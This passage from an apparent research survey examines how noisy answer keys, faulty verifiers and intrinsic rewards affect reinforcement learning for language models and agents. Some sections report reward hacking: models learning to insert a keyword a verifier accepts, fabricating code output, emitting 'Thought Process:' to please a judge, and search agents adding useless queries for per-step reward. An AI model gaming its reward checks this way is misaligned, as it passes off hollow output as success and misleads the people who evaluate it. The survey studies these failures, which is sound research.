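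DRND, one of the competing methods, adds a bonus based on random network distillation to PPO's reward. It hardly improved on PPO in four of the environments. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, it learned nothing, although PPO made some progress. Cho and Tran attribute this to poor credit assignment in the combined reward. The tests on Hallway show that a badly chosen β could have the same effect.

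IRPO also used a different kind of intrinsic reward from DRND. IRPO's rewards encourage the agent to spread out through the environment and do not fade as it learns, so some of IRPO's advantage may come from a stable reward rather than from the new gradient. A test with random intrinsic rewards partly addresses this. With them, IRPO performed worse in one maze and similarly but less consistently in another, and in both it stayed well ahead of a hierarchical method that used the same random rewards.

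Switching to the ordinary gradient once the base policy had started to earn rewards should in theory remove IRPO's bias, but all three ways of switching lowered final performance and made training less stable. The number of exploratory updates also needs tuning. Two updates gave too little exploration, and ten wasted samples without improving the result.

### Which remedies faced each other

None of these studies tests its remedy against any of the others described here:

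| Remedy | Rivals in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Decoupled policies | A2C and PPO with counts, ICM, RND and RIDE |
| Clipped linear reward | Clipped logarithmic reward, accuracy reward, DISDAIN |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | ICM, RND, ensemble disagreement, AMA, EME, EDT |
| CIG | Plan2Explore, RND, ICM, APT, E3B, E3B combined with Plan2Explore |
| IRPO | DRND, hierarchical learning, parameter noise, PPO, TRPO |

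Four of the five rows include RND or a closely related method, but it cannot be used as a common baseline across them because the tasks, learning algorithms and measures all differ. For example, we can infer little about sensitivity to β on Hallway from a result that beats RND at covering a maze.

Some of the remedies could also work together. An exploring policy that receives a bonus for learning progress could collect data for a separate exploiting policy. This combination would guard against both random screens and a badly chosen β. Adding a random screen beyond the goal in Hallway would test whether it does better than either remedy alone.

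## Experiments on language models trained with noisy or wrong rewards

When a language model learns mathematics or programming from a verifier, its feedback is sparse and delayed. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the only reward is one mark, right or wrong, for the whole answer. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model whose solutions to hard competition problems averaged 1,343 tokens. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a mistaken mark updates them all in the wrong direction.

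A reward can be wrong because the verifier misjudges an answer or because the answer key contains an error. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were right, mostly answers that differed from the key in language, formatting or notation. They also report that errors in the reference affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming test. Experimental results seem to conflict on how much such errors matter. In some experiments, models improved a great deal with random rewards, while in others an answer key with 10% wrong answers was enough to lower the final score.

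### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. They changed only the reward rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| An answer earns 1 if it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
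| matches an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues created the incorrect labels by taking the model's most common answer to each question and keeping only the questions where that answer differed from the answer key. They suggest that such labels might help because many are close to the correct answer, and so reward reasoning that is mostly right. They also suggest that the labels reward the model for giving a clear final answer, much as the format reward does.

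The coin-toss reward is harder to explain. Its Youden's index is zero on every question, so the learning equation predicts only random drift.

The gains were smaller on new problems. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition held after the model's training data cutoff, correct labels had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The gains also depended on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with incorrect labels, but two OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct ones, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with spurious rewards.

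### Why a coin toss can change a model

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a behaviour Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Before training with spurious rewards, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and made up the output, because it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of these answers and in 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% instead, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more.

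Prompting could produce a similar effect without any training. When the researchers made each answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. However, code does not fully explain the effect, because the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before when they rewarded answers that matched incorrect labels only if those answers contained no Python.

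Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping. GRPO typically discards an update to a token's probability once that probability has already moved 20% in the update's direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, so GRPO never discards its upward updates, but it does discard downward updates once the probability has fallen below 0.72. If random rewards produce upward and downward updates equally often, the token's probability rises on balance. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both limits, 0.08 and 0.12, so it has no such advantage.

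Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although performance rose or fell by chance in some runs. In the first version of their paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised version of February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation and add that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

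Other researchers dispute this account. Gupta and Joshi describe work that found the clipping bias too small to carry a signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

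The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. Shao and colleagues found that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt could raise the untrained model's score considerably. Part of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from overcoming a poor prompt.

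Memorised answers and Qwen's coding habit cannot explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an early version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but the outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since the rewards contained no information about correctness and the prompts contained no problems, training must have strengthened something the instruction already elicited. An improvement under a noisy reward is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the reward.

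### Checking the incorrect labels

Zhu and Kang examined the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as incorrect. In a random sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had not recognised the key's answer when it was written in a different form.

To remove such labels, they asked the language model GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem. They compared the labels with these answers, first using a program that tests mathematical equivalence and then using GPT-5 as a judge. They refined the judge's instructions until a manual check of 100 examples found no errors. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. The first sample had suggested 40%. A gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred samples, so some correct labels may remain.

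After three passes of GRPO training on the remaining wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower than a model trained on clean labels on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and up to 5.6 points worse on some tests.

Shao and colleagues found a gap of only 5 points between incorrect and correct labels on MATH-500. Correct labels mixed in with their incorrect ones probably explain part of the difference from Zhu and Kang's result, but it is unclear how much, because Zhu and Kang report no run on the unfiltered labels with their own training set-up. The two papers also disagree about the format reward, which was about 10 points worse than incorrect labels in Shao and colleagues' experiments but at least as good in Zhu and Kang's.

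The model trained on wrong labels did slightly better than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Its answers were also shorter, at 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 for the model trained on clean labels. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a confirmation bias loop. The wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give, so it earned 149% more reward on them than on clean labels, and training gave it little incentive to produce other answers.

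The average loss over five benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

### Five fixes that did not work

Zhu and Kang then tried five modified algorithms on data with 50% wrong labels: Dr. GRPO, TIS, DAPO, SAPO and PGFC. TIS corrects for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. DAPO skips groups in which every answer has the same mark and loosens the upper clipping limit, while SAPO adapts the clipping. PGFC corrects for a known error rate, and the researchers gave it the true rate.

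None of the five methods beat ordinary GRPO on the same data by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and they finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. PGFC failed because it assumes that errors occur at random, with the same probability for every question. Here the label was always right for half the questions and always wrong for the other half, so no single adjustment suited both.

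The experiment does not show whether the wrong half misled the model or taught it nothing. Training on the clean half alone would have distinguished between these possibilities, but the paper reports no such run.

In the most damaging test, the answer key for each problem was a random whole number, for example between 1 and 1,000. The model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its score before training, even though the researchers stopped after two passes because performance was collapsing. This is consistent with the gains from coin-toss rewards, because a coin toss rewards right and wrong answers equally often, whereas a random key almost never rewards a right answer. It rewards a wrong answer whenever that answer happens to match the key. When only one answer in a group of 16 is rewarded, its advantage is 3.9, so training strongly reinforces the lucky guess.

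### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made, using BIRD, a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries. It contains many incorrect reference queries. The researchers drew 600 examples at random. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty example, a second checked it, and a third helped settle disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples (62%).

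They then trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones. The models had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS as well as Qwen. On a test set whose errors others had corrected, models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. PGFC, with an error rate of 62%, still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below clean training, and on GPT-OSS-120B it did much worse than GRPO without a correction.

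This is stronger evidence than the mathematics results because the errors were natural and the loss appeared in every model. But it has the same gap, since the researchers did not train on the 228 sound examples alone. Each model also trained on every wrong query ten times.

### Why a wrong key is worse than random flips

A wrong key makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the key gives 12 for a problem whose answer is 15. The verifier rejects every right answer, so δFN = 1. It accepts only the wrong answers that equal 12. If these make up a share f of all wrong answers, then δFP = f and

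J = 1 − 1 − f = −f

If the model never answers 12, J is zero and every answer gets the same mark, so the model learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes answers 12, J is negative, and training makes 12 more common, which raises f and pushes J towards −1.

Averaging J across questions hides such questions and can make wrong keys look better than random flips. If 10% of keys are wrong, the verifier is otherwise perfect, and f is 0.3 on the affected questions, the average J is 0.9 − 0.03 = 0.87. Flipping 10% of marks at random gives J = 0.8 on every question. Yet the wrong keys train the model towards wrong answers on a tenth of the questions, while random flips only weaken the signal.

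Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and the model answers 15 in 40% of its attempts, 12 in 30% and something else in the rest. If the answer key wrongly lists 12, the average advantage in a large group is +1.53 for 12 and −0.65 for 15. With a correct key and 40% of marks flipped at random, it is +0.24 for 15 and −0.16 for any wrong answer. This weaker signal still favours the correct answer, and repeating the question averages out the noise, whereas repeating it with the wrong key reinforces the error. An exploration bonus would not help with a wrong key either, because the verifier would reject 15 even if the model reached it in a new way.

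Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped. Without flips, it reached 75.9%. Zhu and Kang object that such random noise does not resemble practical training, where the verifier usually follows fixed rules. This difference in the type of noise largely reconciles their findings with studies that report robustness.

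Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used random flips. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and, with a set probability redrawn each time a problem came up, inverted every test result for a whole group of answers. With flip rates of up to 20%, the average score on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 point of clean training, although there were so few runs that the data are also consistent with a loss of almost 3 points at 20%. At 30% the average score was 2 points lower than with clean training, and at 40% performance dropped substantially.

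Flipping the rewards of a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, so it keeps its sign when p is below one half. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots in a verifier, and a wrong answer key is a blind spot of this kind.

Flipping the rewards of individual answers did more harm than flipping those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score of Qwen3 8B fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual flips and to 0.891 with group flips. Easy problems may explain the difference. If all eight answers to a problem are right, a clean verifier gives them equal rewards and the model does not change. Flipping the whole group keeps the rewards equal. Independent flips at 10% change at least one of the eight rewards 57% of the time, and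 if they change exactly one, that correct answer gets an advantage of −2.6. These effects cancel out on average, but they add sampling error.

### Wrong labels the model can and cannot produce

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, separated the two cases in the formula J = −f. For inactive noise, they replaced correct labels with text the model was unlikely to produce, so f was about zero. For active noise, they used wrong answers the model had just given. They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks and three on other subjects. The untrained model averaged 24.8% on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7% on the others.

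| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Inactive labels only waste data, so the difference in scores between active and inactive labels estimates the harm from misleading the model. At 50% noise, this harm was 8 points in other subjects but small in mathematics, where most of the loss came from having fewer useful problems. At 90%, active labels left the model worse than before training on both sets of tests. The mathematics scores are uneven (inactive labels did slightly better at 70% than at 50%), so differences of a point or two may be chance. The wrong labels in active noise could also change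 as the model's answers changed, so the model was not trained against a fixed answer key.

Early in training, the model improved almost as fast on problems with wrong labels as on correctly labelled ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shared weights, which let what the model learns from correctly labelled problems carry over to the rest. Their remedy, Online Label Refinement, uses this effect by replacing a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent and has also been the most common one over the course of training. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average mathematics score from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive noise and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active noise.

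Online Label Refinement is a partial exception to the finding that algorithms cannot make up for bad labels. However, its supporting theorem assumes that the model is initially more likely to produce the right answer than the wrong label. In Zhu and Kang's data, the wrong labels came from the model's own most common answers, so the method would at first keep the wrong labels on those problems.

### Errors that a model learns to trigger

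A faulty verifier can be worse than a faulty answer key, because the same trick may earn reward on every question. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier for decimal arithmetic that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model OLMo3-7B learned to start with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Training with a clean verifier led to 85.6% accuracy.

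Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing the word were better or worse than average before training. This also explains why their results seem to contradict those of Shao and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate when rewarded only for using the word "python". Code was associated with correct answers in that model, but with incorrect answers in OLMo3-7B's arithmetic.

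False negatives were less harmful. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English, and a Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved as usual, though later. When they tested occasional use of a perfect verifier, using it every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

Models also exploit verifiers that nobody has deliberately broken. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge, a language model, tended to accept the opening words of a solution. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

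### Computer-use agents with an automatic judge

Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard depend heavily on automatic judges, because most desktop programs do not report whether a task is complete. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (June 2026), Sumyk and Kosovan trained one such agent, UI-TARS, with PPO. A second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, marked each task as done or not done based on the instruction and the final screenshot. This mark was the only reward for the whole sequence of clicks and keystrokes.

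The researchers set aside a third of their own 7,560 tasks to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system. They used these rates in Wang and colleagues' formula to correct the judge's marks. The table shows success rates on three benchmarks, one each for macOS, Windows and Linux.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original agent | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
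| Raw marks, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected marks, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw marks, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected marks, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The judge's raw rewards improved the agent on every benchmark, so a fallible judge was useful even without correction. Sumyk and Kosovan write in their conclusion that raw rewards slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but their figures show a gain of at least 10 points. Correcting the rewards added 5.1 points on average with separate agents and 1.6 with a single agent.

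Why the correction helped is unclear. With one mark at the end of each task, it mostly adds a constant to the reward and rescales it, and Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this leaves policy-gradient learning unchanged in expectation. The correction should matter most for the single agent, whose marks have different error rates on different systems, but it helped that agent least. Larger update steps or chance could explain the extra gain, and they do not report how much the results varied across seeds. The correction also assumes fixed error rates, so it would not stop an agent from exploiting a screen that the judge always accepts.

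### Few models, mostly mathematics and code

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks are mathematical. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

The choice of model can change the conclusion. In the experiment with flipped rewards, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points at a flip rate of 40%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. At that rate J is still 0.4, so the learning equation predicts only slower progress. Zhu and Kang used one model for all their mathematics experiments, and the database tests are the main evidence that their result holds more widely. In its conference version, *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a random reward as a control.

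The comparison between wrong answer keys and randomly flipped marks still relies on separate studies with different models, data and training settings. A direct test would train the same model on the same problems under three conditions: with 30% of the answer keys wrong, with 30% of the marks flipped at random each time answers are graded, and with the problems that had wrong keys left out. Comparing the first and third conditions would show whether wrong labels are worse than no labels.

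## Experiments on language models trained with intrinsic signals

Researchers use intrinsic signals for three purposes when training language models. Some reward a search agent after every step for getting closer to the answer, so that feedback does not come only at the end. Others train without an answer key and reward the model for being confident or for giving consistent answers. A third group keeps the verifier and adds a bonus for unusual answers, to stop the model from settling too early on one way of solving problems.

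### Rewarding each search for the information gained

A search agent queries a search engine several times and then writes an answer. Rewarding only the final answer does not distinguish useful queries from useless ones, and the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a reward for each search.

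After search t, the algorithm measures how likely the model would be to write the correct answer if it had to answer immediately. For a correct answer made up of the tokens a₁ to a_L, it computes the average log-probability

ℓ_t = (1/L) Σ_j log π(a_j | question, searches up to t, a₁ … a_{j−1})

The reward for the search is the change in this value:

r_t = ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}

In one example, the agent had to find the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. Its first search, for Augusta Marie herself, earned −0.39. The next two, for her parents and her mother's date of birth, earned 0.45 and 0.78. Together the three searches raised ℓ by 0.84, so the typical probability of each answer token rose by a factor of 2.3.

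The algorithm then normalises these gains within the group of attempts, as GRPO does, and separately normalises the rewards for the final answers. Each turn receives credit for its own reward and all later ones, so the first search in the example also receives credit for what the next two found.

This signal measures progress towards one known answer, so it still needs the answer key. The mutual information used in exploration theory is instead an expected gain in knowledge about the environment, and it is never negative. The gains in an attempt add up to the final ℓ minus the initial ℓ, much like a potential-based bonus. Such a bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but the guarantee does not apply here because the final ℓ is not zero and the normalisation changes the gains again.

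Wang, Dai and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to answer questions using Google Search, with up to ten turns per attempt and 16 attempts per question. The table shows average F1 scores on seven question-answering benchmarks. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Reward | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
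| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The combination helped the smaller model most, probably because it more often fails every attempt at a question. Scores also rose faster per token used for updates, and the lead over the final-answer reward grew during training. This is evidence of better data use, but the token count excludes retrieved text and does not show how many searches each method needed.

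The evidence for stability is weaker. Wang, Dai and colleagues describe learning as more stable because the training curves rise steadily, but they report no repeated runs with different seeds.

### An independent comparison

The advantage largely disappeared when other researchers tested the method. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, reimplemented IGPO and three other methods in the same code and used them to train agents on the same 9,000 questions. The agents could search a local copy of Wikipedia up to four times per question. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key, averaged over five benchmarks. Hermes and Search-R1 are two formats for a model's search requests.

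| Model and format | Final answer only | IGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | 45.5 | 29.7 |

IGPO was ahead in one of five settings, by half a point, and far behind in two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's probabilities are too unreliable to show whether a search helped. This explanation fits poorly with the original results, in which the smallest model gained the most and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 8.3 points. The two studies also used different search engines, turn limits and measures of success, so the cause remains unclear.

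With Qwen3-8B and the Hermes format, the agent trained with IGPO also made 2.99 searches per question, compared with 1.72 for the agent trained on final answers. In a separate test on 2,000 questions, it had already seen about 40% of the documents it retrieved, compared with 4% for the other agent. Zhao and colleagues argue that when the final answer earns little or nothing, the rewards for individual searches dominate and encourage more searching.

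The normalisation could contribute to this. If the average gain in a group is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a search that changes nothing receives a reward of (0 + 0.1)/0.5 = 0.2, so the agent can increase its reward by adding useless searches. If the average gain is positive, the same search receives a negative reward, and the agent may stop too soon. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, IGPO's agent ended up making exactly one search per question.

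In one of Zhao and colleagues' side tests, IGPO may have used data better than the final-answer reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B on only the 5,679 questions answerable from both versions of their document collection, IGPO scored 47.9 and the final-answer reward 46.1. With all 9,000 questions, the final-answer reward scored slightly higher. Both differences are small, and each score averages four answers per question from the same trained model, so the scores don't show how much results vary between training runs.

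### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong answer key can do more damage under IGPO than under a reward for the final answer alone. In an example from Wang, Dai and colleagues, a training question asks who wrote *Childhood*. The key lists Leo Tolstoy, but Nathalie Sarraute also wrote a book with that title. When the agent found Sarraute's book, it received −0.81 for the search and nothing for its answer.

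With a final-answer reward, a wrong answer key that none of the 16 attempts matches mostly wastes data. Yang and colleagues call this inactive noise. Under IGPO the noise becomes active, because searches that make the wrong answer slightly more likely still receive higher rewards than others, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences.

Wang, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies errors in the key, but they call it robust because it scored lower than GRPO on only 3.6% of test questions. They did not measure how many training keys were wrong or add errors deliberately, so this figure cannot show how many wrong keys the method tolerates.

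Zhao and colleagues came closer to such a test by accident. The standard Wikipedia collection lacked the supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The agent trained on final answers still got 1,697 of these right at least once, apparently from memory. For 866 of them, some of its attempts were right and others wrong, so GRPO reinforced searches that had probably contributed nothing to the right answers. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, a larger effect than the choice of training method had. On the incomplete collection, all four methods scored almost the same, so there is no sign that information gain protected the agent from this noise.

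Later methods compute or use the signal differently. *CIGPO* (2026) measures the answer's probability with a frozen reference model, so the reward for a given search does not shift as the policy changes. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to decide which partly finished searches to continue. In *TIPS*, Xie and colleagues (2026) use another type of per-turn reward and report that it improves exact-match scores over PPO by 11.8% in relative terms.

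*InfoPO* (2026) removes the answer key from this part of the reward. It compares the probability of the agent's next action with and without the latest observation:

r_t = average over the next action's tokens of [log π(token | with observation) − log π(token | observation hidden)]

A wrong answer key cannot corrupt the intrinsic reward in *InfoPO*, but the method combines it with an outcome reward, which can still be wrong. The intrinsic reward also measures only how far an observation changed the agent's behaviour, so the agent can receive as much reward for misleading information as for useful information.

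### Confidence in place of an answer key

The outcome reward itself can also come from the model. One common rule is to sample several answers and reward each one that agrees with the majority:

r = 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0

Another is to reward low entropy, which means that the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. For an answer of T tokens,

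r = −(1/T) Σ_t H(π(· | question, text so far))

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that training with low entropy as the only reward improves reasoning. It notes that most exploration methods do the opposite and raise entropy.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the improvement as sharpening, in which training makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. Suppose the most common answer to a question has probability p, and a KL penalty with weight κ holds the model near its current policy. The best policy for the majority-vote reward then gives that answer the probability

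p′ = p e^(1/κ) / (p e^(1/κ) + 1 − p)

With κ = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% if training reaches this optimum in each round. He et al. prove that the answer approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct. This result requires the penalty to be measured against the latest policy. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, the answer would stay at 64% with κ = 1, but it would still end up close to 100% with a typical κ of 0.001.

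Sharpening can raise average accuracy without teaching the model anything new. Suppose that on half the questions the right answer is the model's most common one, with a probability of 50%. On the other half the right answer has a probability of 20% and one wrong answer has a probability of 40%. Average accuracy starts at 35%. After complete sharpening the model always gives its most common answer, so it is always right on the first half and always wrong on the second, and average accuracy rises to 50%.

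He and colleagues saw this amplification when they used an entropy-based reward to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. Training changed whether the model's most likely solution was correct for only three problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. For the other 22, it only strengthened the model's original preference.

### From early gains to collapse

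The same researchers then trained the model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with correct labels. At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with correct labels on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried different temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of answers per question, with five kinds of intrinsic reward, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

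The sharpening theorem doesn't fully explain this collapse. It assumes that the most common answer to each question never changes. Accuracy should then level off at the share of questions whose most common answer was right at the start (50% in the example above). But in the runs that collapsed completely, almost none of the rewards agreed with the correct labels, so many right majorities must have become wrong. A likely reason is that the model uses the same weights for every question. A model that gave the same answer to every question would earn the full majority-vote reward, so the reward does nothing to keep the answers correct.

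The five rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting declined slowly, as did self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, but a hundred have only 0.00003.
- The two entropy-based rewards led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and raises the average confidence.

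He and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who attributed the early gains to learning the right output format and the later decline to the loss of transitional words that support reasoning.

Over 600 steps, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He et al. repeated the test with three random seeds each for 32, 128 and 512 problems. The model collapsed in all three runs with 512 problems and in none with 32. These repeated runs are better evidence about stability than a single curve, but they compare datasets rather than an intrinsic reward with an extrinsic one.

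Training on small datasets was safe even when almost all the rewards were wrong. When the researchers trained the model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was incorrect, its scores on other problems still improved. They suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing much elsewhere. The KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 after training on 32 problems, and about twice that after training on 512. As with the coin-toss rewards, a higher test score does not show that the rewards were right.

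The time to collapse also varied with the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a version of the Qwen model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning remained stable throughout the run. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with correct labels. He and colleagues propose using the step at which a model collapses as a test for choosing models, and say that it takes little compute and needs no correct labels. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the correct ones, and measuring that requires labels.

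They propose instead that the model check its own answers. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, checking an expression is much easier than finding one. When a model marked its own expressions, the accuracy of its marks fell at around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while its solutions continued to improve. Self-checking worked much better than an entropy reward. However, one of the two models without instruction training learned with only one of the two checking prompts tested, so a small change in wording could decide whether training succeeded.

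These methods use no verifier, so they face no verifier noise, but the majority vote that serves as their answer key has its own errors. Every such error rewards a wrong answer during training, because the vote always picks an answer that the model already gives.

### A bonus for surprising answers

Confidence rewards reduce the variety of a model's answers on purpose. Training with a verifier also tends to reduce it, as Rad and colleagues' model predicts, and researchers call this entropy collapse. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, try to slow it by adding a bonus for answers that the model finds surprising. For an answer with tokens o₁ to o_T, the surprise is

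B = −(1/T) Σ_t log π(o_t | question, o₁ … o_{t−1})

One of the entropy-based rewards that He and colleagues tested is exactly this quantity with the opposite sign. The difference is that *CDE* keeps the verifier's reward and limits the bonus:

r = r_ext + β min(|r_ext|/c, αB)

The constant α scales the surprise, and c sets the limit. Suppose right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, with α = β = 1 and c = 2. A right answer with a surprise of 0.3 then gets 1.3, while wrong answers with surprises of 0.3 and 0.1 get −0.7 and −0.9. The bonus cannot exceed 0.5, so a wrong answer always gets less than a right one. Training rewards unusual right answers most and penalises confident wrong answers most.

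Dai and colleagues first tried a count-based bonus. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and counted how many answers fell into each region. Most answers landed in a few regions, so the counts barely distinguished them.

They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems using GRPO and the surprise bonus, with several schedules for the bonus's weight β. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks and the share of problems from the 2024 AIME competition that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

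| Weight of the bonus | Average accuracy | AIME 2024, solved once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Constant | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| High at first, then dropped abruptly | 50.6% | 48.5% |

The bonus helped only if its weight fell during training. With a constant weight, the model's entropy kept fluctuating and average accuracy was no better than without a bonus. The best schedule slowed the loss of entropy and gave a smoother curve, but its 2.4-point improvement is the best result from four schedules compared on the same benchmarks. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gain in average accuracy on the 2024 set amounts to less than one problem. Averaging 16 answers per problem reduces noise in testing, but it doesn't show how much retraining with a different seed would change the result.

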